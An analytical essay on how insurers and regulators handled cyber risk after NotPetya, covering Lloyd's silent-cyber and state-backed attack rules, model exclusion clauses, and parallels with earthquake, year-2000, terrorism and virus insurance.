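Property insurers learned in June 2017 how much a computer attack could cost them, two years before Lloyd's required its underwriters to affirm or exclude cyber losses. The lawsuits over that attack centered on a clause that Lloyd's did not address until 2022.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

M.E. Doc was an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. Attackers broke into the Ukrainian company that made it and hid malware in its updates. On 27 June 2017 the malware, NotPetya, began encrypting data on infected machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their files and the machines stopped working. NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia. At the American drug company Merck it infected about 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and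 more than 40,000 in all, disrupting production, research and sales.

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies that together covered up to $1.75 billion in losses beyond the first $150 million. Most of its insurers refused to pay for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people acting for Russia were very likely responsible. Many insurers later settled, but eight, with $699 million at stake, did not. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, ruled against those eight. They had argued that "hostile" covered any government act of ill will, but the judges, who must read exclusions narrowly, held that the exclusion required military action. The trial judge had also pointed out that the insurers knew cyberattacks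 were becoming more common and had not changed the old wording. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before a hearing in the state's Supreme Court (*Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, Bloomberg Law, 2024).

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its property insurer, Zurich. Mondelez claimed $100 million for damage to 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and for other losses. Zurich refused the claim in June 2018, arguing that NotPetya was a hostile or warlike act, and the two had settled by November 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The parties did not disclose the terms of either settlement.

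Insurers treat NotPetya as the classic case of silent cover. Verisk, a data company that estimates insured losses, attributed about 85 percent of the insured loss to silent property policies. Artemis, a reinsurance news service, put the total insured loss near $3.3 billion. Merck accounted for about $2 billion of that, with $250 million coming from a cyber policy and the rest supposedly from silent cover.

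"Silent" describes Merck's property policies poorly, because they defined physical damage to include the corruption of computer data and covered income lost when a malicious act knocked out the company's equipment. Mondelez's policy, as Garrie and Rosen (2019) quote it, covered damage from "the malicious introduction of" machine code. Both companies had express cover, and both disputes were about whether an old war exclusion took it away. The policies would probably have met a rule that required insurers to affirm or exclude cyber losses.

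### From advice to a rule

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority was working on cyber insurance risk before NotPetya. It had reviewed the industry in 2015 and 2016 and had already written to insurers when it published *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), eight days after the attack. The statement, SS4/17, suggested that insurers reduce unintended exposure by charging for the risk and covering it expressly, excluding it, or capping what they would pay. Boards were to review their silent exposure at least once a year. An insurer that had measured its silent cover and held capital against it could still leave the policy wording unchanged.

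Few insurers had made that much progress by January 2019, when the Prudential Regulation Authority reported on a follow-up survey. Some firms estimated in stress tests that a cyber event could be as severe as a major American natural catastrophe. Most firms were confident that their reinsurers would pay but could not always support this with evidence, and the few that had looked closely were worried. Claims staff often could not recognise a cyber loss claimed under another kind of policy. The regulator had seen little evidence that boards received any information on silent exposure. It asked insurers for action plans by mid-2019.

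In July 2019 Lloyd's turned this advice into a rule in market notice Y5258. It defined cyber risk as any risk of cyber-related losses from malicious or non-malicious acts, involving tangible or intangible assets. Underwriters had to reword every policy that was silent on such losses. The requirement took effect in four phases.

| Policies starting from | Main kinds of policy |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | Damage to the customer's own property, such as factories, power stations, ships, cargo and art |
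| 1 July 2020 | Accident and health, crime, political risk, space, agriculture |
| 1 January 2021 | Most liability cover, including that of directors, professionals, airlines and motorists |
| 1 July 2021 | Reinsurance of liability policies, employers' liability in the United States, marine war |

Silent policies remained in force for longer than these dates suggest. The rule applied to a policy when it started or renewed, so a one-year factory policy sold on 31 December 2019 could stay silent until the end of 2020. Agents who sold policies on an insurer's behalf did not have to comply until their own agreement with the insurer came up for renewal. Where local law prohibited new wording, the policy stayed silent. Insurers were told to count such a policy as granting cover, which warned them of the risk but did not change the customer's cover.

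The insurance broker Marsh criticised Lloyd's definition of cyber risk in *Recent Clarifications in Traditional Insurance Lines* (2020). The definition itself used the word "cyber", and it listed loss of data as an example of an accidental act, although data loss can result from either an attack or an accident. Marsh's main objection was that the definition classified losses by whether their cause was malicious, when a property insurer needs to know whether the damage is physical. Marsh considered a burnt factory a property loss however the fire started.

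Four times between January 2020 and January 2022, Lloyd's asked underwriters to formally confirm that they were complying. *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a Lloyd's presentation to a committee that advises the US government on insurance, reported that 97.2 percent of policies had a clause clarifying cyber cover. The figure is based on what underwriters reported about their own policies. It also counts a small shop's policy the same as an oil refinery's, and it combines policies that grant cyber cover with those that exclude it.

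Lloyd's library of wordings held more than 300 clauses for affirming or excluding cyber cover. Each clause may be clear, but large companies usually buy cover from several insurers, and Marsh warned that a single programme could contain conflicting wordings. For example, if two insurers each cover half of a company's fire losses but only one covers fires that follow a computer failure, the company collects $5 million after a $10 million fire of that kind.

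Other measurements support the view that silent cover has fallen, at least in Britain. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, cites the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2022 stress test. Silent cover made up about 7 percent of insurers' losses in each of three scenarios (a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a ransomware epidemic), much less than in 2019. In Bermuda, where the supervisor also expects insurers to affirm or exclude cyber cover, 50 percent of insurance groups and 37 percent of commercial insurers still had some silent exposure. The rating agency AM Best tested 579 property insurers against a silent cyber loss of $12.5 billion and found that 18 would have dropped at least one level on its scale of capital strength, according to Claims Journal's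 *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in ‘Silent Cyber’ Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). All these figures depend on how insurers or analysts read the policy wordings, and courts may read them differently, as they did with the war exclusion in Merck's policies.

### One fire under two clauses

In November 2019, less than two months before the first deadline, the Lloyd's Market Association published two model exclusions for property policies, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401. *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020), a note from the law firm Hinshaw, reproduces them. Both exclude any loss to which a "cyber act" or a "cyber incident" contributed. A cyber act is one that is malicious, criminal or merely unauthorised, and a cyber incident is an error in using a computer system or a failure of the system.

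LMA 5400 restores cover for a fire or explosion that results directly from a cyber incident, unless a cyber act contributed to that incident. LMA 5401 restores no cover. Small differences in what happened to a factory's furnace can therefore determine whether insurance pays to rebuild.

| What happened | Silent policy | LMA 5400 | LMA 5401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware shuts off the cooling and the factory burns | Disputable | Excluded | Excluded |
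| A faulty software update shuts off the cooling and the factory burns | Disputable | Covered | Excluded |
| Staff shut down the network to contain malware, the cooling stops and the factory burns | Disputable | Excluded | Excluded |
| A faulty update shuts off the cooling and the furnace cracks without a fire | Disputable | Excluded | Excluded |
| An electrical fault starts a fire, and a computer failure keeps the sprinklers off | Probably covered | Excluded on a literal reading | Excluded on a literal reading |

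The sprinkler fire illustrates Marsh's complaint that many of the new clauses could exclude an ordinary fire because technology played some part in it. A judge who reads exclusions narrowly, as the Merck judges did, might still make the insurer pay for most of the damage. But the owner would have to go to court for that, and the clause was meant to avoid litigation.

LMA 5400 also makes the owner's cover depend on whether somebody meant harm, which can be hard to establish. NotPetya arrived in a routine update from a trusted supplier. An owner whose furnace failed and caused a fire after such an update would not know at first whether the policy covered it, and the insurer would have good reason to look for evidence of an attack.

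### What the insurers chose

Marsh reported in *Silent Cyber* (August 2020) that most insurers had excluded cyber losses, with or without a write-back, although they could also have complied by affirming cover in full or up to a lower limit. Their wording varied widely, and in some cases the cover had become less clear than before. The insurers said they feared that one event could cause losses under many policies.

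Marsh gave no figures, and it had reason to complain about exclusions because it finds cover for buyers and had policies to offer clients who wanted to fill the gap. Its account is still credible. Marsh told its clients plainly that Lloyd's had not required anyone to exclude, even though this weakened its complaint. The insurers' stated reason was accumulation, which makes cover unprofitable in the worked example above even when the odds are known. Insurers also had only six months between the rule's announcement and the first deadline, and they had model exclusions ready to copy.

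Reinsurers pushed insurers in the same direction. In its December 2019 note *Cyber Coverage in Property and Casualty Insurance Programmes*, Marsh expected that if reinsurers restricted cyber cover, insurers would have to pass the restriction on to their customers.

It is harder to say how many of these exclusions insurers would have adopted without the rule. Property insurers had usually included some form of cyber exclusion for nearly two decades. Neither the supervisor nor Lloyd's had called the older clauses inadequate, but Marsh saw insurers cite the new rules when imposing tighter exclusions. Prices were already rising and terms tightening across the insurance market. Outside Lloyd's, Allianz and AIG also announced that they would affirm or exclude cyber cover across their traditional policies, and Marsh noted that many large insurers around the world were revising their wordings whether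 or not the rule applied to them.

This leaves no clean comparison market. Comparing Lloyd's with other insurers would understate the rule's effect if the others were copying Lloyd's, and counting the exclusions at Lloyd's would overstate it if all insurers were reacting to NotPetya. The evidence is consistent with the rule bringing exclusions forward and making them stricter in property insurance, where they were already common. The rule probably changed liability insurance more, because most liability policies had not addressed cyber risk.

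Marsh suggested that customers refuse the new clause, negotiate a milder exclusion, or buy a separate policy to fill the gap. Refusal was not possible at Lloyd's, where an insurer without such a clause would have broken the rule. Separate policies tended to be expensive and might not replace everything the exclusion had removed.

### Whether customers found cover elsewhere

A company that loses cyber cover in its property policy can buy a stand-alone cyber policy. That market has grown. According to Currat and colleagues, customers worldwide paid $15.3 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, twice as much as in 2020.

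Premiums are a misleading measure of cover, though, because they rise with prices even if nobody buys more. Ransomware claims rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, and insurers raised prices in response. At Lloyd's, cyber premiums grew in 2020 mainly because prices rose. In 2021, when the last two phases of the rule took effect, prices rose substantially and underwriters provided less cover. Customers who had just lost silent cover were therefore shopping for cyber insurance when less of it was available.

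It is unknown how much of the market's later growth the Lloyd's rule caused, but it is probably a small part. The world market grew by an average of 31 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, a period that starts before the rule, and by 5 percent a year since. About two thirds of premiums come from North America, where early data-breach laws created demand, as did insurers' removal of breach-response costs from ordinary commercial policies. Exclusions can therefore send customers to a new market, but these did so without the Lloyd's rule.

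Most of the growth would not have helped the factory's owner. Stand-alone cyber policies typically pay for experts to investigate an attack, ransoms, lost data and income lost while systems are down. They generally exclude physical damage and injury, which their insurers expect property and liability policies to cover. If the owner's property policy includes LMA 5400 or LMA 5401, a fire started by malware is usually covered by neither the property policy nor the cyber policy.

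Some insurers have since developed policies for physical damage from cyber events, which Currat and colleagues describe as a response to the two exclusions. These policies are stronger evidence that the rule created something new, although Lloyd's had already announced a category for such business, coded CZ, after a consultation in October 2014. Marsh reported in 2020 that capacity for physical damage was limited. Even for ordinary cyber losses, a company could buy at most $500 million to $750 million of cover, less than half of what Merck's property insurers had promised in 2017.

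Insurers cover a very small share of all cyber losses, about 1 percent according to an estimate cited by Currat and colleagues. That figure is rough, since estimates of the world's yearly cyber losses run from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion. It can only fit the lower end of that range, because 1 percent of $10 trillion is $100 billion, over six times what insurers collected in cyber premiums. If losses are near the top of the range, insurers cover far less than 1 percent. The study finds that lack of demand explains more of the gap than lack of supply, and that small and medium-sized companies are the least insured. The Lloyd's rule cannot help companies without cyber insurance, because it only governs the wording of policies.

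NotPetya gives a rough idea of how much cover large companies may have lost. Garrie and Rosen cite an estimate from the US Department of Homeland Security that the attack did $10 billion of damage. Insurers bore $3.3 billion of that, about a third. If every property policy in the 85 percent share had carried LMA 5401 and no customer had bought a replacement, the insured loss would have been about $500 million, or 5 percent of the damage. Many customers would have bought something, so the true effect would be smaller, and the victims of NotPetya were unusually well insured. But the insured loss would clearly still have been lower, because property policies carried most of it before the rule and insurers have been removing cyber cover from those policies.

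In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. It was an accident and caused hardly any physical damage. Under the LMA clauses, it was a cyber incident. A property policy with LMA 5400 would pay only if a fire or explosion followed, and one with LMA 5401 would pay nothing. The new property wordings were therefore clear about whether this event was covered.

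The stand-alone policies were less clear. A company whose own computers crashed could turn to the system malfunction cover that is now common in these policies. A company that lost income because a supplier's computers crashed needed contingent business interruption cover, which is not standard and often applies only to suppliers named in the policy. Even so, Allianz attributed a third of its cyber claims above €1 million in 2024 to non-malicious incidents.

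### Whether insured customers became safer

The rule might have led customers to prepare better even while it reduced cover, if those who bought explicit cover also improved their security. Insurers have given them reasons to. After the ransomware losses, many insurers required multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), software that detects intruders on each machine, and networks divided to stop malware from spreading. They raised prices, capped ransomware payouts, and in some cases gave discounts for better protection. They have also moved from annual customer questionnaires towards automated scans of customers' systems.

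Claims have become less frequent in some parts of the market, or at least stopped rising, and Currat and colleagues credit this mainly to better security among insured companies. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, Pain and Romanosky (2026) likewise describe insurance as a way to both manage and transfer cyber risk. Insurers require basic security standards, monitor threats, and pay for experts who help a customer recover.

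Claims can fall, however, without any company becoming safer. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Sixty use multifactor authentication and have a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, and forty don't use it and have an 8 percent chance. The insurer expects 4.4 claims a year. If it refuses to renew the forty, it expects 1.2 claims from the remaining 60, or 2 per hundred, although no company has changed its security. Some of the forty will install multifactor authentication to get their insurance back, and the insurer can take credit only for those improvements. Counting them would require following the companies that insurers turned away, as well as similar companies that never applied.

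Uninsured companies have also improved their security over these years, under pressure from regulators, customers and attacks. Meanwhile, the average claim by a large company has become much more expensive. The evidence on ransom payments conflicts. The insurer Coalition reported in 2026 that a record 86 percent of affected businesses had refused to pay, while a survey by the security company Semperis found that payment had become more common. Coalition may insure better-prepared companies, or its advice may help them refuse.

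Experts also disagree about how far to trust insurers with this job. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurance can do it for AI. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the history of cyber insurance into periods of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. In that chronology, insurers reshaped their business around the losses they were suffering. The evidence on security fits this, since insurers made stricter demands on customers after the ransomware claims, and those demands had little to do with clauses in property policies.

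Woods and Wolff also describe warranties in which security companies promise to pay if their product fails to stop an attack. These warranties are close to Grossman's remedy for cases where a seller can't prove a product's quality, and no rule forced the companies to offer them.

The Lloyd's rule led insurers to prepare for cyber losses. They read their policies, counted exposures they had only guessed at, and reduced the cover they had given by accident. Lloyd's now requires them to test their portfolios against four cyber disasters, including a ransomware epidemic and the failure of a cloud provider. Customers who lost cover had a reason to protect themselves better, but the attestations and stress tests do not measure whether they did.

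### State-backed attacks: from exclusion to a separate product

Property insurers had shifted cyber losses to the stand-alone cyber market, so the risk of one attack causing claims on many policies was now concentrated there. In August 2022 Lloyd's notice Y5381 required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impaired a state's ability to function or its security. Policies also had to make clear whether they covered computers outside the country under attack, and set out how the parties would decide which state was responsible. The 2019 rule, by contrast, had let insurers choose whether to affirm or exclude cyber cover.

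The old war clauses needed revision. Lloyd's knew of more than 40 in use, and the most common dated from 1938. As in 2019, the Lloyd's Market Association had already published model exclusions, this time four of them. The strictest excluded losses from any state cyber operation. The mildest still covered computers outside the affected countries that an attack damaged by accident, as NotPetya damaged Merck's.

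Underwriters also wrote their own versions, which Lloyd's sorted into seven types in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Y5433, 2024). To see how the types differ, suppose a state-backed attack cripples country A and spreads to a company's computers in country B, which is not at war.

| Type of clause | Attack outside any war | Attack as part of a war | Whether Lloyd's allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
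| 1. Excludes all state-backed attacks | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| 2. Excludes attacks in war and all losses from attacks that cripple a state | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| 3. As type 2, but covers losses outside the crippled state | Covered | Excluded | Yes |
| 4. As type 3, but also covers attacks in war outside the warring states | Covered | Covered | Not from January 2025 |
| 5. As type 2 or 3, with a different test for a crippled state | Depends on the clause | Excluded | Yes |
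| 7. No clause, or one that does not meet the rule | Disputable | Disputable | Not from July 2024 |

Type 6 consists of clauses that Lloyd's had temporarily exempted, and Lloyd's will not renew the exemptions. The dates in the table are for insurance, and reinsurers had somewhat longer to stop using type 7. Underwriters must report twice a year which types they use.

Lloyd's banned type 4 but still allowed underwriters to cover cyberattacks in a war. From 2025, they had to grant that cover expressly and separately, and could no longer take on the risk by leaving a gap in an exclusion.

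A customer with a type 3 clause knows more about its cover than Merck did, but its claim may still depend on which state was behind the attack, whether the attack was part of a war, and how badly it damaged the target country, all of which are hard to prove. Merck and its insurers spent years disputing who had launched NotPetya, and the courts decided the case without settling that question. Currat and colleagues note that judges may not yet have ruled on the new exclusions.

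Insurers including Canopius already sell cover for cyber war, which is part of the risk that had been excluded. Lloyd's notice Y5486, *Risk Codes Guidance and Mapping Notes* (2026), creates a separate category for this cover, with the code WY, from the 2027 year of account. The code applies to policies that expressly cover cyber war, alone or alongside a stand-alone cyber policy. Lloyd's will not let underwriters use it to reintroduce the banned clauses.

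Lloyd's uses such codes to record what its underwriters sell, and says it adds them only when it needs them for oversight or the market asks for them. A new code therefore suggests that someone is selling the cover or intends to. Lloyd's created the code almost four years after it ordered underwriters to exclude these attacks, and the first premium figures will come no earlier than 2027. They will show whether customers with an exclusion are buying back the cover it removed, or whether cyber war cover remains a specialty for a few large companies.

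## Earlier forced choices: earthquakes, the year 2000, terrorism and viruses

California required home insurers to offer earthquake cover long before the Lloyd's rule on cyber losses, and it has measured for decades whether people buy cover for a risk that their main policy excludes. Insurers and companies also took positions on the year-2000 computer fault, terrorism and viruses, sometimes without a rule requiring it. For each risk, it is useful to ask what institutions had to say or offer, which answers they could give, whether the rule came before the disaster, and who paid.

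### Earthquakes: insurers had to offer, and tried to leave

Ordinary American home insurance policies exclude earthquake damage. In the early 1980s, California's insurers feared that judges would not enforce the exclusion when another cause, such as a builder's negligence, had contributed to the damage. In 1984 the legislature made the exclusion binding whatever else had contributed to the loss, and in return required insurers to offer earthquake cover with every home policy from 1985 (Marshall 2017, *The California Earthquake Authority*). The state's Supreme Court later overturned the ruling that had alarmed the insurers (Roth 1998, *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*), but the requirement to offer cover remained.

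An insurer must offer earthquake cover when it sells a home policy and again every second year, stating the limits, the deductible (the part of a loss the owner bears) and the estimated premium. Insurers normally decide whether to accept an application, but here the homeowner creates the contract by accepting the insurer's offer. The insurer therefore cannot refuse earthquake cover because the house is old or stands near a fault.

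The rule made insurers carry earthquake risk but did not make them study it. Before the mid-1980s, they charged about $2 per $1,000 of cover for a standard house anywhere along the coast. Roth explains that so few people bought the cover that nobody worried whether the rate was right. Rates later became more complicated, but Marshall reports that insurers still priced the cover poorly in the years before 1994, even though the law guaranteed that they would accumulate earthquake risk.

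The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. The industry estimated insured losses at $2.5 billion that February and $12.5 billion by July 1995, more than all the earthquake premiums insurers had collected that century. About 40 percent of homes in the Northridge area had earthquake cover. The state later estimated total damage at more than $20 billion, so insurers paid for as much as three fifths of it, partly with earnings from other kinds of insurance and from other states.

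Insurers then asked the legislature to repeal the offer law. Homeowners had heard about the payouts and wanted the cover, and the legislature refused. The only legal way for an insurer to avoid more earthquake risk was to stop selling new home policies. By January 1995 companies with 93 percent of the market had restricted or stopped such sales, according to the California Earthquake Authority. Mortgage lenders require home insurance, so a rule about optional cover now threatened house sales throughout the state.

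The legislature first reduced what insurers had to offer. From 1995 they could comply by offering a "mini-policy" that had a 15 percent deductible, instead of the usual 10 percent, and covered up to $5,000 for belongings and $1,500 for living elsewhere during repairs. If an earthquake did $30,000 of damage to a house insured for $150,000, the higher deductible would cut the payout from $15,000 to $7,500.

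In 1996 it created the California Earthquake Authority, a public body without state money that sells earthquake cover through private home insurers. An insurer that joins meets its duty by offering the Authority's policy instead of its own. Insurers with 72 percent of the home market joined. If all insurers had joined, the plan would have provided $10.5 billion for claims, enough for an earthquake two and a half times as costly as Northridge. Insurers would have supplied $6 billion, only $1 billion of it in advance. Reinsurers would have covered $2 billion and Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway $1.5 billion. A charge on policyholders after the earthquake would have raised the remaining $1 billion.

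Even after this, insurers did not return at once. Each member's share of the charges after an earthquake depended on how many earthquake policies it sold, and Roth observed that a member could reduce that number only by selling fewer home policies.

The Authority kept the cover on sale, but many homeowners gave it up. By law its premiums must meet the full expected cost, and in many areas they were higher than before. The Los Angeles Times' *Quake Authority Begins Offering Insurance Policy* reported that the state's insurance commissioner called the new prices accurate and the old ones too low, while the campaign group Consumers Union called the new ones unfair. At the end of 1994, 31 percent of home policies on dwellings had earthquake cover. The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Coverage Experience Five Year Trend* (2002) puts the share of homeowners with cover at 33 percent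 in 1996 and 17 percent in 2000. The biggest drop came in 1997, when most customers were moved to mini-policies and many faced higher rates. In 2025 the share was 15 percent, according to the department's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*.

Price explains some of the decline. In 2025 homeowners paid an average of $1.62 per $1,000 of earthquake cover, about half the $3.38 they paid for their home policy, and because of the deductible they would receive no payout after many earthquakes. Marshall, who was the Authority's general counsel, adds that its research found some owners mistakenly think their home policy covers earthquakes, while others wrongly expect the government to rebuild their houses. According to the state's statisticians, earthquake cover also declines with time after a major earthquake.

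Businesses are a rough comparison group for households, because no law requires insurers to offer them earthquake cover. In the mid-2010s about 8.5 percent of insured commercial properties had it, compared with about 10 percent of all residential policies. Businesses differ from households in many ways, and the law may have raised take-up more in 1994 than it did later. Still, the small gap gives little sign that repeated offers persuade many people to buy at a price they dislike.

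A short-lived California programme shows how much the form of the choice can affect the number of people insured. In 1992 the state added a charge to home-insurance bills that bought up to $15,000 of earthquake cover. Marshall calls the programme compulsory, while Roth reports that about 90 percent of homeowners bought the cover. Far more people had it than ever accepted an offer of earthquake insurance. But the programme was badly underfunded, and the legislature abolished it after a year. Roth calculates that the Northridge earthquake would have brought $1.2 billion of claims against about $400 million in the fund.

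The evidence suggests that earthquakes led homeowners to make their houses safer and that offers of insurance had little effect. Roth cites surveys by the geographer Risa Palm and her colleagues in four counties, all covered by the offer law since 1985. In 1989, between 5 and 9 percent of homeowners in each county had done anything to reduce earthquake losses. By 1993, 20 to 25 percent of homes in the two counties shaken by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake were bolted to their foundations, compared with less than 10 percent in the two southern counties. In 2016 the Authority raised its discount for strengthening old houses from 5 percent to as much as 20 percent, but this reaches only the minority of homeowners who buy its policies.

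A gap may also be opening in the duty to offer earthquake cover. Surplus-lines insurers, which sell cover that the state's licensed ("admitted") insurers won't provide, are expanding in parts of California prone to wildfire. Insurance Journal asked in 2025 whether they must offer earthquake cover, since it reads the duty as applying to admitted insurers, though the California Insurance Code's *Section 10081* (2011) refers to "any insurer". If surplus-lines insurers are exempt, an insurer can avoid the duty and still sell home insurance.

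### The year 2000: a disclosure rule with a deadline

Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Companies knew when the failure would come, which they could not know for an earthquake, and they had to finish repairs before 1 January 2000 to prevent it.

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, issued general advice in October 1997 and more specific advice in January 1998. The share of annual reports that mentioned the year 2000 rose from 10 percent in early 1997 to 70 percent after the second notice. Many of the new passages gave investors little information. IR Impact's *Millenium nightmare* (1999) reports that SEC staff read the filings of 1,023 companies and found that 64 percent gave no specific timetable and only 22 percent gave an estimated cost.

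The SEC replied in July 1998 with detailed guidance, its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998). A company had to make disclosures about the problem if it had not finished assessing it, or if the consequences would be material, meaning large enough to matter to investors, without counting on its own repairs. It had to describe its state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. Without clear evidence that it was ready, it had to assume that it was not, which gave companies with good systems a reason to produce that evidence.

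Companies gave more specific answers when asked more specific questions. SEC staff compared 349 companies' annual reports for 1997 with their quarterly reports for September 1998 (SEC, 1999).

| Companies that disclosed | Annual report for 1997 | Quarterly report, September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to computer systems | 76% | 98% |
| Exposure to suppliers and other outsiders | 32% | 87% |
| Completion dates for stages of the work | 6% | 74% |
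| A worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Estimated future repair costs | 19% | 60% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |

The table covers only these 349 companies, all of which had written something on the subject. In December 1998 the staff wrote to 973 companies that had written nothing, asking them to explain the omission or amend their reports.

Companies told the Senate committee on the Year 2000 problem that they hesitated to share what they knew about their systems, because customers might sue if a statement proved wrong. *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the committee's 1999 report, describes a law it had sponsored to protect them. Under the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), a plaintiff could not generally use a company's labelled readiness statement as evidence that its contents were true. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to prove,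 by "clear and convincing evidence", that the company had known it was false, meant to mislead or been reckless. The Act also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law.

When investors sued under the securities laws, the Act did not cover statements in SEC filings, where the SEC's rule applied. An earlier law gave forecasts in those filings some protection if the company attached meaningful warnings. Companies therefore had good legal reasons to write many warnings in their filings and to be franker with their customers. In February 1999, after both the guidance and the Act, the Senate committee still complained of "bare-bones disclosure".

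Insurers addressed the same problem without any rule requiring them to. In 1997 and 1998 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, filed year-2000 exclusions with state regulators, and most states approved them. The property version restored cover for a fire or similar damage that followed from the computer fault, much as LMA 5400 does for accidental computer failures. Insurers argued that insurance covers accidents and that a failure on a date known in advance was not an accident. After 2000, some companies tried to recover their repair costs under older property policies. The telephone company GTE sought hundreds of millions of dollars, but a federal appeals court ruled for its insurers in 2004.

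That gave them a strong incentive to prepare, and American government and business spent an estimated $100 billion doing so. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that the date passed with hundreds of reported faults, none seriously disruptive.

It is unknown how much of the preparation the disclosure rule caused. Three quarters of the 349 companies were already describing computer repairs before the detailed guidance came out, so the rule cannot have started that work, though it may have sped it up or prompted companies to check their suppliers. Contingency plans rose from nothing to 59 percent, which could mean that companies made plans because they had to report on them, or that they reported plans they already had. Banker, Natarajan and Ravindran (2001), in *Y2K spending by entrepreneurial firms*, used the filings to study which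 companies responded most aggressively. The filings suit that question, but they can't show what the same companies would have spent without the rule. Private companies would be a natural comparison group, but they did not have to file.

Stockbrokers had the clearest record of progress, but the SEC did more than require disclosure. It made them report on their repairs twice, brought cases against some that broke the reporting rules, and proposed to close any broker whose systems were not ready by 15 October 1999. In July 1998 a third of all brokers had finished repairing their critical systems, and by March 1999, 56 percent of a group of large brokers had. These figures cover different groups, so they do not measure a trend. It was also impossible to separate the effect of the reports from that of the threat of closure.

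Countries that had started late and spent less also had few problems. The Senate committee found this somewhat surprising and suggested that latecomers had copied repairs that others had worked out, turned back their clocks or switched to manual operation. Tests late in 1999 also put the expected failure rate of chips built into machinery at 0.001 percent, down from earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent. The committee concluded that the spending was justified, but it was assessing a campaign that it had helped to lead. If the danger was smaller than people feared, the smooth New Year is weak evidence that the repairs prevented serious failures, and even weaker evidence that the rule did.

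### Terrorism: refusal banned, extreme losses shared

Before September 2001, American insurers rarely mentioned terrorism in commercial property policies or charged for covering it, so "all risks" policies covered a bombing. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers paid most of it.

Reinsurers reacted first, and most excluded terrorism at the January 2002 renewals. State regulators do not control the wording of reinsurance contracts. Insurers then faced the risk alone. The Insurance Services Office drafted exclusions, and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had approved them. The typical property exclusion applied once an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, so it removed coverage for the losses that would ruin a customer. Owners of large buildings, and the banks that lent to them, warned that construction would stall.

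Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. It did three things at once:

- It voided existing exclusions for acts of foreign terrorism that the government certified. An insurer could restore an exclusion if the customer agreed in writing, or did not pay the extra premium within 30 days of being told of it.
- It made commercial insurers offer terrorism cover on terms not materially different from their cover for other losses. The insurer could set a price, subject to state law, and the customer could decline.
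- It promised that the federal government would pay most of the largest losses, and charged insurers no premium for the promise.

An insurer that collected $1 billion of premiums in the relevant lines in 2002 and lost $1 billion to an attack in 2003 would have paid a deductible of 7 percent of those premiums, or $70 million, plus 10 percent of the remaining $930 million. Its share would have been $163 million and the government's $837 million. Congress has since raised both percentages to 20, so the same insurer would now pay $360 million and the government $640 million. Neither insurers nor the government owe anything for losses above $100 billion in a year. The government can recover some of what it pays through a surcharge on commercial policies.

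Marsh found that 27 percent of its larger American clients bought terrorism cover in 2003, 49 percent in 2004 and 58 percent in 2005, and the share has stayed near 60 percent since. Before the attacks, nearly every such company had this cover without knowing or paying for it, under policies that did not mention terrorism. The Act therefore left fewer of these companies covered than in 2001, but far more than the exclusions of early 2002 would have.

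Take-up rose as prices fell, and terrorism cover usually added only a few percent to the cost of a property policy. Many lenders also required it. The federal promise to pay for most of the damage from the worst attacks probably did more to keep insurers offering cover than the legal duty to offer it. When the Act was close to lapsing, as in 2005 and 2014, insurers prepared exclusions that would take effect if Congress did not renew it. These exclusions don't show which mattered more, because the promise and the duty would have ended on the same day.

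The Act set no security standards for buildings, and it did little to make insurers study the attacks they feared most. An insurer that excluded nuclear, biological and chemical damage from other causes could also exclude it when terrorists were responsible. The government has not certified any attack under the Act, so its loss-sharing arrangement is untested. Advocates of a federal backstop for AI losses nonetheless treat the Act as a model.

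### Viruses: an exclusion written fourteen years early

The 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS kept guests away from hotels in Asia, and the insurers of one chain, Mandarin Oriental, paid it about $16 million. American insurers took such claims as a warning. Business interruption cover pays for income lost when a business cannot operate, usually after physical damage, and a lawyer might argue that a virus on the furniture counted as damage. In 2006 the Insurance Services Office filed a standard exclusion for loss caused by any virus or bacterium that could cause illness. It told regulators that property policies were never meant to cover such losses and that the exclusion only made this clear. Most states accepted it.

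No rule forced insurers to take a position or to offer the cover to customers who lost it. In 2018 Marsh and the reinsurer Munich Re began selling a separate policy for losses from epidemics, but almost no one bought it before 2020.

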